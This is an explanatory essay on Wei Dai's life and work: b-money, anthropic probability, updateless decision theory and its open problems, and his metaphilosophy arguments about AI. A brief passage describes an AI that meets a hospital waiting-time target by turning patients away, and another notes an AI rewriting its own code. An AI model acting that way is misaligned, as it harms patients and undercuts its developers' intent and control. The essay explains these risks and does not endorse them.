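# Wei Dai on updateless decision theory, metaphilosophy and neglected AI risks

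## Who is Wei Dai, and how did a cryptographer come to write about AI?

Wei Dai is a cryptographer and independent researcher. He wrote Crypto++, a free library of encryption code, and proposed b-money, a design for electronic cash that the Bitcoin white paper cites. People who work on the risks of AI know him for updateless decision theory, a proposal about how a rational agent should choose, and for his long-running argument that AI systems will have to be good at philosophy. Nearly all of this work appeared on mailing lists and web forums. He guards his privacy. When Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, released an interview with him in June 2026, an AI voice read the edited transcript in place of a recording.

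By his own account the worry about AI came before the cryptography. Dai (2025), in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, recalls reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* as a first-year computer science student and starting to fear an eventual AI takeover. He thought he was neither clever nor diligent enough to help with the central problem, and he assumed that plenty of better people would turn up to work on it. So he took no AI courses. He went into applied cryptography instead, on the theory that more secure networks would lower the danger a little from the edge of the field. This is a recollection some thirty years after the event, but the record fits it reasonably well. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* has him starting a thread called "tunneling through the Singularity" in September 1997, more than a year before b-money. (The Singularity is the supposed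 point at which machine intelligence outruns human intelligence.)

### Cryptography and b-money

The Cypherpunks were programmers who hoped to protect privacy with encryption rather than laws, and they argued on a mailing list of the same name. Dai's first thread there, in August 1994, was about a scheme for trusted time-stamping. Over the next year he analysed systems for anonymous email, and in November 1995 he announced version 1.1 of Crypto++. Dai calls Crypto++ the first general-purpose open-source cryptography library, and says he wrote it partly because of AI risk.

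Dai announced b-money almost as an afterthought in a message of 26 November 1998, archived as *Wei Dai's original b-money announcement alongside PipeNet 1.1*. Most of the message is about PipeNet, his protocol for anonymous communication without long delays. Dai had found that a receiver working with some of the relays could trace a caller by altering or swapping packets. The new version prevented this with layered sequence numbers and authentication codes, which are short tags that expose tampering.

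Dai designed b-money so that people who know each other only by pseudonym could trade. In *b money* (1998), he observed that cooperation needs money and a way to enforce contracts, and that governments have traditionally supplied both to people and firms they can identify. He described two protocols. In the first, every participant keeps a copy of the accounts and updates it when somebody broadcasts a signed payment. He called this version impractical because it needs a broadcast channel that nobody can jam and that reaches everyone at the same time, but he used it to motivate the second, in which a subset of the participants keeps the accounts.

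Dai guesses that others missed this because most people working on electronic payments were trying to connect to the banks. He thought of money as a way for everyone to keep track of how much society owes each person, which a public ledger can record without a bank or gold behind it. Nick Szabo devised a similar scheme, BitGold, at nearly the same time, and the cypherpunk Hal Finney later built a related system. The rest of the list found b-money interesting but mostly didn't pursue it.

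Ten years later Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, wrote to Dai to describe Bitcoin's design and ask how to cite b-money. Three of the emails survive in *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails*, where the editor's introduction describes Dai as not particularly interested. Dai agreed in a comment under his post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), telling another researcher that he tends to be sceptical of new ideas and that the habit "backfired spectacularly once", when he gave Satoshi little attention. He still thinks the habit has served him well in general.

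### Copies, universes and probability

Months before b-money, Dai posted *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998) to the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. In the message, dated 15 January, he invited readers to discuss "the idea that all possible universes exist". The questions included what the set of all possible universes is, what probability to give to being in this universe rather than another, and whether we should expect, before looking at a universe, that it contains many observers. He offered three papers as a starting point, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. In *Re: algorithmic complexity of God* (1998), posted the same day, he remarked that Schmidhuber and Tegmark had reached similar and complementary ideas without citing each other.

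The questions challenge the ordinary theory of choice. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. The standard advice is to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If every dollar counts the same, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $100 is worth $10, so $15 in hand is better. The probabilities change by Bayesian updating, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how likely each made what the agent then saw. Suppose one bag holds nine red balls in ten and another holds one in ten. If someone picks a bag at random and draws a red ball, the odds that it is the redder bag go from even to nine to one.

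You can also try to predict which observer you are. Reasoning about this, or about what your own existence is evidence for, is called anthropic reasoning. The best-known example is the Doomsday argument. Suppose that about 100 billion humans have lived so far, and that the total will eventually reach either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you are a random draw from all humans who ever live, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two in the first case and one in 2,000 in the second. Bayesian updating on the mere fact that you are among the first 100 billion therefore shifts the odds a thousandfold towards early extinction.

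Much depends on who counts in "a random draw from all humans". The pool could arguably include chimpanzees, future digital minds, or exact copies of you in a distant galaxy. Philosophers call this pool a reference class, and there is no generally accepted way to choose it. It is also unclear how confident you should be that you are the original if a machine duplicated you overnight. And if every possible universe exists, there may be infinitely many of you, in which case calculating a probability by counting people gives infinity divided by infinity.

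Dai's early answer dates from an everything-list thread of January 1999. It later acquired the name UDASSA, from "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The unit is the observer-moment, a snapshot of one mind at one instant, which one can in principle write down as a long string of bits. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it programs made of random bits. Each string x then gets the weight

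weight(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over every program p that prints x.

Short programs dominate the sum, because each additional bit halves a program's contribution. The resulting weights are called the universal distribution. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you reason as if your present moment were drawn from all observer-moments according to these weights. For a human, the shortest program presumably contains the laws of physics plus directions for finding one brain at one time. Two people in the same universe share the same physics but need different directions. If your directions are ten bits longer than your neighbour's, you have about a thousandth of your neighbour's weight.

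The theory is attractive because the weights add up to a finite total even when there are infinitely many observers. But the weights behave very oddly, as Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* shows. Two people who feel equally real can differ enormously in weight because one of them is easier to find, and your own weight changes as you walk around. Rice also tries the theory on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. After heads they wake her once; after tails they wake her twice and erase the first waking from her memory. When she wakes, she has to judge how probable it is that the coin landed heads. If all three wakings take equally long programs to specify, the answer is one third. If one bit specifies the result of the toss and tails needs another bit for the day, the answer is one half. Rice could not tell which description is right, which is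 a serious problem for a theory meant to provide such probabilities.

Paul Christiano, later a leading AI safety researcher, reinvented the idea in 2011. He credited Dai when he learned of the earlier version, though Dai had given up the idea by then.

He explained why with a thought experiment posted to the everything-list in September 2007, in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007). A mad scientist has scanned your brain and imprisoned you in a computer simulation. He throws a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 duplicates of you, all running in parallel. You must then guess whether the die shows 0, and the scientist will support your family if you guess right. Every copy runs the same deterministic program, so they all give the same answer.

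Nine of the ten possible results contain one copy of you each, and the tenth, where the die shows 0, contains 91. Since 91 of the 100 copies are in that world, your probability of being in it is 0.91 under the self-selection assumption. But answering "no" rescues the family in nine results out of ten, while "yes" rescues them in only one. Dai would answer "no" because he cares about the family, and the number of copies makes no difference to them.

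Finney, who had given UD+ASSA its name, agreed with Dai about the answer but not about what it showed. He suggested that if the copies lived apart for a few days, you would find it compelling to think that you are one of the 91. You would still bet the other way for your family's sake, so perhaps the example shows nothing about subjective probability. Dai drew the opposite lesson: "we end up ignoring it, so why bother?" Another member of the list, Stathis Papaioannou, noticed that the case depends on the family not being duplicated. If the prize were a pleasure for the guesser, the copies would count. He was right, but his point helps Dai more than it hurts him, because the two cases differ in what the guesser wants.

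When Dai reposted the argument in 2019, in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a reader raised a more technical objection. Picking one copy out of ninety adds about six and a half bits to a program, which cuts each copy's weight to roughly a ninetieth, so under the universal distribution the ninety copies together might weigh no more than one person. The figure of 0.91 would then no longer apply in this example, but Dai's point still holds for any case in which an observer's weight does not match the stakes of the choice.

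In a companion message, *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai objected to the universal distribution itself. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, each with its own distribution, and no evident reason to prefer one. Computation is also only a small part of mathematics, so he saw no reason why a universe should have to be computable. He had tried weighting things by the length of their description in set theory, but met the same problems. He would have to choose a set theory, and some structures can't be captured by any set. He concluded that nobody needs an objective measure, and that the weights people give to different universes can express how much they care about what happens in them.

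Dai worried that somebody would build UD+ASSA into an AI, which would then be unable to believe in anything uncomputable, whatever evidence it saw. Bruno Marchal replied that even a simple formal system of arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist. But an AI could prove this and still assign zero probability to encountering one. Bayesian updating could never raise that probability, because it only multiplies the prior.

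Dai had been moving towards this position for years. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) imagined an oracle with no consciousness, built to serve some goal by answering questions. It would search all possible worlds for instances of itself considering the same question. It could then judge each answer by what would happen if every instance gave it, without ever having to ask which instance it was. Dai later recalled that he had looked into decision theory as the source of probability, and realised that an agent that never updated its beliefs could avoid the whole anthropic problem. This idea developed into updateless decision theory. Finney was the only person who seriously tried to follow the idea at the time, and he did not like it. Dai admits that the early version was far more complicated than it needed to be.

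### From mailing lists to LessWrong

From 2002 Dai also posted on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences. People there were already discussing what is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend or value. For example, an AI that was told to cut hospital waiting times and did so by turning patients away would be following its instructions literally but not doing what its users intended. The related term "corrigible", which came later, describes an AI that lets people correct it, change it or shut it down, even in the middle of a task. Dai says he first argued for pausing AI development on SL4 in 2004, on the grounds that making AI safe is so technically difficult, and he believes he was the first to do so.

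In 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a forum about rationality that grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias. He published two dozen posts there by the end of the year, and in March 2010 he invited members of the everything-list to follow him. He liked its threaded comments, voting and fairly strict standards of clarity.

His method has hardly changed since. A typical post states a problem in a few paragraphs, perhaps suggests a direction, and leaves the rest to the comments, where the discussion is often much longer than the post. Rice's timeline lists 142 comments under the post that introduced updateless decision theory and 255 under "Metaphilosophical Mysteries", from 2010. He has written few formal papers, mostly on cryptography. After an early conference submission received what he calls nonsensical peer review, he stayed away from academia. A software product let him stop paid work in his late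 twenties, so he has never needed to persuade a department or a funder that a question was worth his time.

In 2019 Wei Dai asked on LessWrong why so much discussion was happening in private Google Docs, and later that year he wrote a post in favour of "Forum participation as a research strategy". Text also suits him personally because, as he writes on his LessWrong profile, it puts less time pressure on him, though he thinks he has come to avoid live conversation too much.

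The same profile includes his side of a dispute over whether authors should be able to ban critics from their own posts. Dai holds that offence is about status, and that strong criticism nearly always implies its target deserves less status. A critic can therefore hardly avoid offending, and even excellent authors will be poor judges of such criticism. He would let authors mute a commenter for themselves while everyone else could still read the comments. Defenders of bans answered that a few persistently hostile commenters drive good writers away, and that important criticism usually gets its own post. Dai was thinking of smaller criticisms, such as pointing out an obvious mistake or an unanswered counterargument, which nobody would write a whole post about.

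Around 2010, Dai did some of his research on a closed mailing list about decision theory, whose members included Vladimir Nesov and the philosopher Gary Drescher. In one exchange, which Dai made public in the 2019 repost, he replied to a suggestion from Nesov with two new test cases on which Dai's own theory did badly. He added that he was not sure whether it failed on them for the same reason as on an earlier one. Dai traces this habit of looking for flaws in his own ideas to cryptography, where the flaws in a design are subtle, other people enjoy finding them, and the only defence is to look for them first. He now suspects that self-doubt and independence explain most of his success, more than any special intuition. But he rates the style as terrible for gaining influence, since people have tended to ignore his ideas for a decade or two at a time.

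## What is updateless decision theory, and why does its author now doubt it?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the plan that looks best before it observes anything, instead of updating its beliefs and then choosing. Philosophers mostly argue about two other theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act that would cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it picks the act that would be the best news about the world. The two disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. A causal agent takes both because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box, while an evidential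 agent takes only the closed box because people who do so tend to end up rich. Both agents update on what they observe before choosing, which a UDT agent does not do.

Besides Newcomb's problem, Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes Sleeping Beauty, the prisoner's dilemma, how to choose if all possible worlds exist, and what a decision is. Before UDT, he had toyed with the idea that nobody can change the quantum state of the universe, and that when you decide, you select the branch your consciousness continues into. In the comments, he described his interest as mostly philosophical and said he had no interest in AI in 1997, when he wrote the earliest post on the list. That is hard to reconcile with his later memory of fearing an AI takeover as a student, unless he meant that he had no interest in building AI.

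### The 2009 proposal

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code S and a string of bits X, which contains all your memories and sensory data, and you must return an output string Y. The question is what S should be, so "Run S" doesn't answer it.

Dai treated the universe as a program too. At some point this program, P, runs S on the input X, and how P continues depends on whether S returns Y or Z. By choosing an output, you choose how every program that runs S on X will continue. You also affect programs that contain something logically tied to S, such as a differently written routine that always gives the same answers.

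The agent may not know which program its universe is. Dai therefore gave it a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U that scores their histories taken together. When X arrives, the agent considers each possible output and estimates what all these programs would do if S returned it. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, it chooses the Y that maximises

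sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where E is a combination of histories, one for each program, and M is the probability of that combination if S returns Y on X.

An ordinary Bayesian agent that saw a coin land heads would set the probability of the tails worlds to zero. Dai's agent keeps considering those worlds unless its output doesn't affect them. It can still respond to evidence. In Dai's example, someone draws all the balls one by one from an urn with five red and five white balls, and the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. The plan with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the fraction of remaining balls that are red, so after one red draw the agent says 4/9, as a Bayesian would.

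Dai left two large gaps. Nobody knew how to write M, which he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". An agent can't work out every consequence of its own code, so it needs probabilities for mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted, a problem known as logical uncertainty. Dai also had no method for translating a person's vague wants, about things like friends and food, into preferences about how programs run.

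### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging is the case that best separates UDT from its rivals. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and you must decide whether to pay.

Dai wrote this as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses ends with $100 either way. If Omega is instead right with probability q for both kinds of AI, paying averages 50 + 5,000q dollars and refusing averages 5,100 − 5,000q. Paying therefore has the higher average when Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

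A causal or evidential agent that has seen heads refuses to pay, because it now knows it is not in the world where it could get the $10,000. But either agent would have agreed to pay if asked before Omega examined it. According to LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory*, this kind of conflict matters for AI because a system that disagrees with its earlier self has a reason to rewrite its own code.

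Dai did not specify how the predictor works, but the agent must rely on M to examine it and conclude that returning "give $100" makes a prediction of "give $100" more likely. This is harder than the arithmetic.

### From single outputs to whole policies

Within months Dai found a fault. Suppose Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

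Copy 1 considers what would follow if S returned A on input 1. The other copy runs the same program, so copy 1 might conclude that it would return A too, or might be unable to tell. But copy 1 has equal grounds to conclude the same about B, so the options tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing. Picking the best output for each input therefore doesn't guarantee the best overall plan. Dai had assumed it would, because the agent takes its copies into account. A designer can rig M so that the copies succeed, but only by doing the coordination for them.

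His repair of February 2010, UDT1.1, makes the agent choose a policy, a complete plan f that gives an output for every input. It picks the f that maximises

sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f. Only then does it look at its input and return what f prescribes. In the example there are four policies, and two of them earn the money. Both copies run the same calculation and settle on the same one, say "A if 1, B if 2", and each looks up its own number.

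The absent-minded driver problem shows the advantage of sticking to a plan, and it involves only one person and no Omega. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in 1997, and Dai discussed it in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). A driver will pass two exits that look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p). The best p is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

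Now he reaches an exit and wonders which it is. With p = 2/3 he gets to the second exit two times for every three times he gets to the first, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. His expected payoff from there seems to be

3/5 × [p² + 4p(1 − p)] + 2/5 × [p + 4(1 − p)],

which is highest at p = 1/3. A driver who follows this advice at every exit averages 1 instead of 4/3. If he keeps revising his probability to fit his new habits, he homes in on p = 4/9, which is still worse than the original plan. The calculation goes wrong because it counts a trip past both exits twice, although the trip pays only once.

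Aumann, Hart and Perry had already argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that careful reasoning at the exit does not contradict the plan. Dai found their solution needlessly complicated. It accepts continuing with probability 2/3, but if the driver cannot randomise, it accepts no plan, even though always continuing is clearly better than always exiting. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, traced the paradox to the one-third answer to Sleeping Beauty and argued that it vanishes for those who answer one half. A UDT agent can avoid that dispute because it recomputes 2/3 at each exit without asking where it is. Commenters on Dai's post rightly found this unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, since UDT gives him the right action but does not answer his question about where he is.

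### Timeless and functional decision theory

Dai wrote his 2009 post partly out of impatience, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been discussing a "timeless decision theory" (TDT) without publishing it. A TDT agent draws a causal diagram of the world in which the output of its own algorithm is a variable, and it chooses as if it were setting that variable. Omega's model of the agent depends on the same variable, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But it still updates on what it observes, so it doesn't pay the counterfactual mugger.

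Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT) at MIRI. It is close enough to UDT that Dai calls it MIRI's variant. An FDT agent asks what would be true if the mathematical function behind its decision had one output rather than another. The remaining difference is how to answer that question. Soares, quoted on the LessWrong page, says that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of causal diagrams and still wants something more like evidential reasoning, in which an agent uncertain about mathematics conditions on each possible output.

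The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin, and nobody would ever blackmail you again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because a blackmailer who could predict the refusal would probably not have threatened it. Schwarz calls this "insane" because you are already being blackmailed, and nothing you do now can change that. He also denies that FDT agents simply do better, because although they face fewer threats, a causal agent does better once it has been threatened.

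This criticism applies to UDT only if the blackmailer is an extraordinarily good predictor. If ruin would cost you the equivalent of $1 million, and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, a UDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Otherwise it pays. When it does refuse, its defenders can respond that Dai was asking a different question, which was what S to write. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count the threats it will never receive, but he denies that an act is rational just because the best-designed agent would do it.

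He also objects to the reasoning about impossible outputs. If a function in fact returns A, then "the function returns B" is mathematically false, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if FDT recommended two boxes, the closed box would be empty and would also hold a million dollars. UDT has the same difficulty, hidden inside M. An agent that hasn't finished computing its own output can perhaps treat it like an unknown digit of pi and consider each possibility. But the agent can still reason badly if it knows too much about itself. For example, if it is sure it always takes the best option, it might conclude that if it took $5 with $10 on offer, the $5 would have to be worth more.

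For practical purposes, Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory, cares about others and is proud enough to defy blackmailers. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. That claim is less convincing for AI systems that can inspect each other's code.

### The problems Dai listed in 2023

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, published in September 2023, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. At first it had seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew that the remaining ones would stay open for so long. He listed seven open problems and said he had mostly stopped working on them when he turned to metaphilosophy.

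One reason for doubt is selfishness. Dai asked "Where do selfish values come from?" in a 2011 post, and UDT has no good answer. Suppose a machine will copy you tonight, and one copy will wake in a red room and the other in a blue room. In the morning someone will ask the red copy to give up $100 so that the blue copy gets $1,000. Tonight you want the red copy to agree, since you care equally about both. But if you wake up in the red room and are selfish, you will want to refuse. Values that refer to "me", "here" or "now" are called indexical, and an agent that has them would rewrite them if it could. UDT avoids the conflict only because its utility function scores whole histories of the world. The function can favour the red copy or the blue copy, but not "whichever one I am". Humans seem to have preferences of that kind. One commenter proposed favouring the original over the copies, and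 another replied that it isn't always clear which one is the original.

UDT also turns questions about anthropic probability into questions about preference, so it needs no further fact about which probability is correct. The LessWrong user cousin_it put the idea this way in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010): "You're all your copies at once." In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, her best policy is to buy at any price below 67 cents, as if heads had a probability of one third. If she cares about the average result per waking, she should buy only below 50 cents, as if that probability were one half.

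Dai knows of no good reason to think this is wrong. But somebody still has to say which preference is correct, or show that none is, and he noted that "we don't have a great track record of solving ethical problems". The trouble is that Beauty may have no settled view about averages and totals until a theory requires one, and I don't think calling the problem ethical makes it any harder.

The most damaging problem involves the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose players are paired at random for a single game from a group of two UDT agents and one CDT agent, and nobody knows who is who. A UDT agent reasons that the other UDT agent will choose as it does.

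| What the agents do | Average for each UDT agent | Average for the third agent |
|---|---|---|
| UDT agents cooperate, CDT agent defects | 1.5 | 5 |
| All three defect | 1 | 1 |
| Third agent switches to UDT, all cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The UDT agents cooperate, since 1.5 is better than 1, and the CDT agent gets 5. It would get 2 less if it switched to UDT. A major argument for UDT had been that other agents would want to adopt it, but this CDT agent has a good reason not to.

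Some commenters thought this was just the familiar advantage of seeming similar to people while secretly being different. Dai answered that the agents are not deceived, because everyone knows the group contains a CDT agent and assigns the right probability to meeting it. Another commenter suggested that any small group does well against a larger one that cooperates internally. But a lone UDT agent grouped with two CDT agents gains nothing, so the decision theory must matter as well as the relative size of the groups.

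Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, gave the most developed reply. In her unfinished model of "haggling", each agent starts by trying for its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some coalition can guarantee its members what they demand. Three identical hagglers all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly, it may be able to defect while the others cooperate. The CDT agent could therefore become a slow haggler and lose nothing. Kosoy first claimed that haggling always leads to efficient outcomes, but withdrew the claim while answering Dai's questions, because sufficiently different hagglers can all end up defecting.

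Kosoy also thinks it is a mistake to look for a theory that wins everywhere, since even a rock "wins" a game of chicken against any sensible driver, who swerves to avoid it. Dai replied that a rock has no decision theory, so it doesn't raise the puzzle of an agent that reasons well and still prefers CDT. On selfishness, Kosoy compared agents that neglect their copies to people who keep putting off what they earlier resolved to do, and thought rational agents would resolve the conflict by negotiating. That may be right about rational agents, but it doesn't give a selfish human a reason why the copy in the red room should pay.

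Dai found Kosoy's account of the three-agent game plausible if the mathematics works out. He was less happy that the outcome depends on each agent's prior (its starting assignment of probabilities), which Kosoy considers subjective. He had made a similar complaint about the universal distribution in 2007. Kosoy believes that progress since UDT supports its central intuition, even if every early formalisation fails. Dai still called most of the problems wide open, because in his experience new ones appear whenever a philosophical solution looks close.

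The other four items are about games and logic. Agents may race to commit themselves before they have thought about what others will do. Games between UDT agents are generally more confusing than games between CDT agents. Humans can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should judge which other decisions are linked to theirs. And nobody has a satisfactory account of "if my algorithm returned B".

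A bargaining problem that Dai posed earlier combines several of these. Suppose the millionth digit of pi determines which of two AIs gets control of some resources, and the resources will always be more useful to the AI that doesn't get them. Before calculating the digit, both would agree that the winner should hand the resources over. Once they know the digit, the winner can only lose by doing so. If the winner should still honour a deal it would have made before it knew the digit, it is unclear how much of its mathematical knowledge it must set aside when making decisions.

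### Work since 2024

Researchers have continued to work on UDT. Martín Soto, who had been working with Abram Demski on an updateless treatment of logical uncertainty, published "Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems" in February 2024. Demski defended an "open-minded" version of UDT that August and proposed a "geometric" one in November 2025. Cole Wyeth wrote about the pitfalls of building UDT agents in July 2025. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties an agent would preserve when it modifies itself, and argues that one can rarely show that an agent would preserve a property by considering that property alone. If he is right, the old claim that agents would choose to become and stay updateless depends on the rest of their design.

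In *UDT1.01* (2024), the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor offered an explanation for the slow progress. The number of possible policies grows extremely fast. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are already about 10^308 policies. No shortcut works in every environment, because for any policy you can invent a world that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all others. UDT1.1 avoids this problem in theory by assuming that the agent's prior already contains an enormous amount of information about its world. Diffractor would restrict the range of possible worlds and have the agent learn from experience which predictions and commitments matter in its own world.

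## Why does he think AI must be good at philosophy?

Dai came to metaphilosophy through decision theory. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes a way of answering philosophical questions correct. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recalls that at about 35 he began to ask where decision theory comes from. It seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, but nobody could say exactly what those philosophers were doing.

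He also argued on practical grounds, in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), that to build an AI that is good for people, humans must either solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or understand philosophy well enough to program an AI to do it. He thought they would probably have only decades. Understanding philosophy seemed slightly easier to him, if only because fewer people had tried.

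Intelligence alone might not make an AI good at philosophy. Dai's example is the kind of AI he had worried about in 2007, which starts from the universal distribution and could never discover that this is a mistake. Humans can at least suspect that it is, which is odd, since philosophical ability can hardly have helped our ancestors find food. Dai suggested that nearly all minds may have this ability, that evolution may have produced it as a side effect of something else, or that we may just have been lucky. If nearly all minds have it, AI may acquire it without special effort, but if we were lucky, somebody will have to build it in.

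### The argument

By 2019 Dai had a more general worry, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Choices about the far future rest on answers to philosophical questions, such as which beings matter morally.
2. Nobody has a generally accepted method for checking these answers.
3. Training an AI works best where somebody can check its answers.
4. So AI may speed up technology more than wisdom, and people may gain the power to shape the far future before they know how to use it.

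How much this matters depends on how much value a philosophical mistake would lose. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) said that a good long-term future requires getting many hard questions right. A reader called William_S answered that this might be true only of the best possible future, and that a pretty good one might be much easier. Dai agreed that we could get lucky, but didn't want to rely on it. He referred to his essay "Beyond Astronomical Waste", which considers whether our civilisation could influence universes bigger or richer than this one. If it could, a future full of happy people might still miss most of the value within reach. William_S accepted this as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as proof that we are doomed without it. That seems right, because the argument shows that a mistake could lose an enormous amount of value, but not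 how likely one is.

### Why the answers are hard to check

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai described philosophy as a debate that might not be settled in any fixed number of rounds. Mathematicians, by contrast, can usually end a dispute with a proof. Each philosophical argument can draw objections, which can draw replies of their own. If every argument had three replies, the tenth round would contain about 59,000 arguments and the twentieth about 3.5 billion. Philosophers who have read the same arguments still disagree, and because they have explored only a tiny part of the debate, an argument that looks decisive today may have a fatal objection that nobody has found.

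Dai compared philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit its earlier output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and leaves the right answer, but someone watching can never be sure that the latest answer is the final one.

Dai considered training an AI to imitate philosophers. He divided what they do into three parts: they think of new arguments, they judge existing ones, and what they have read gradually changes how they do both. He thought machine learning might capture the judging, and developers could then have a computer search for the arguments that score highest. But there are few examples from which an AI could learn how people come up with new philosophical ideas, and nobody can observe the gradual changes in a philosopher's head. Dai saw no way to be confident that leaving out these two parts would be safe in the long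 run.

One reader suggested building better and better models, testing them against human reasoning they had not seen, and acting only on conclusions that most of them found acceptable. Dai replied that all the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems, and that nobody would test for this because nobody would have thought of those problems yet. He preferred to give the best AI researchers and philosophers a safe place to work with no deadline, though this would require the rest of the world to wait.

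Philosophers also disagree about what good philosophy is. Another reader imagined an AI trained to write like Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher known for dense writing about the instability of meaning. Philosophers who value clear definitions and logical argument would call its output bad philosophy, but followers of some other traditions would say the same of an AI that appealed to evidence and logic. Whoever grades the AI's answers during training therefore favors some traditions' standards over others'.

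### Six theories of value

The disagreement extends to metaethics, the study of what moral claims and values are, and whether they can be true. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), Dai listed six possibilities that he could not rule out. He did not say what each would ask of an AI, but they point to very different designs:

1. **There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to follow them.** An AI would need to reason well enough to discover these facts.
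2. **There are such facts, but they motivate only part of most minds.** Designers would also have to make the AI care about the facts, and decide how much weight to give people's other wishes.
3. **There are no universal values, but there are right and wrong ways to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences.** An AI would have to learn the right way and apply it to each person.
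4. **There is no right way, but each person would settle on stable values after enough reflection.** An AI should help people reflect and otherwise stay out of the way.
5. **Reflection leads to different places depending on accidents, such as whether you drank a cup of coffee first.** An AI that helps you reflect would partly choose your values, so someone would have to decide what influence it may have.
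6. **There are no facts about what anyone should do, or even about what is rational.** Designers could not look for the correct decision theory and would have to choose one.

As an example of the last possibility, Dai suggested that perhaps no decision theory does best in every situation and there is no agreed way to pick an overall winner. His later three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which the causal agent does best, is a small case of this and makes the possibility seem less remote.

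A reader complained that nobody can test any of the six, and preferred to study how values arise in simple systems such as chess computers. But a designer can take a position on metaethics without meaning to. Dai pointed out in the comments on *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) that researchers who ignore how people should think about their values in effect assume that people can't be wrong about them. If people can be wrong, an AI built on that assumption would not help them avoid moral errors. An AI designed to pursue objective moral truth could be just as disastrous if there is none.

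### When a value loses its object

People's values can also stop making sense when they learn more about the world. Peter de Blanc described this problem in artificial agents in 2011, and Dai applied it to people in "Ontological Crisis in Humans" (2012). An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God.

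Suppose she ranked outcomes by how much they would please God. Her new model of the world has no God in it, so she can no longer rank them. One of Dai's readers suggested that she could do what God would want if God existed. Dai doubted that many believers need this solution, because they have cared about other things all along and can use those to guide them instead.

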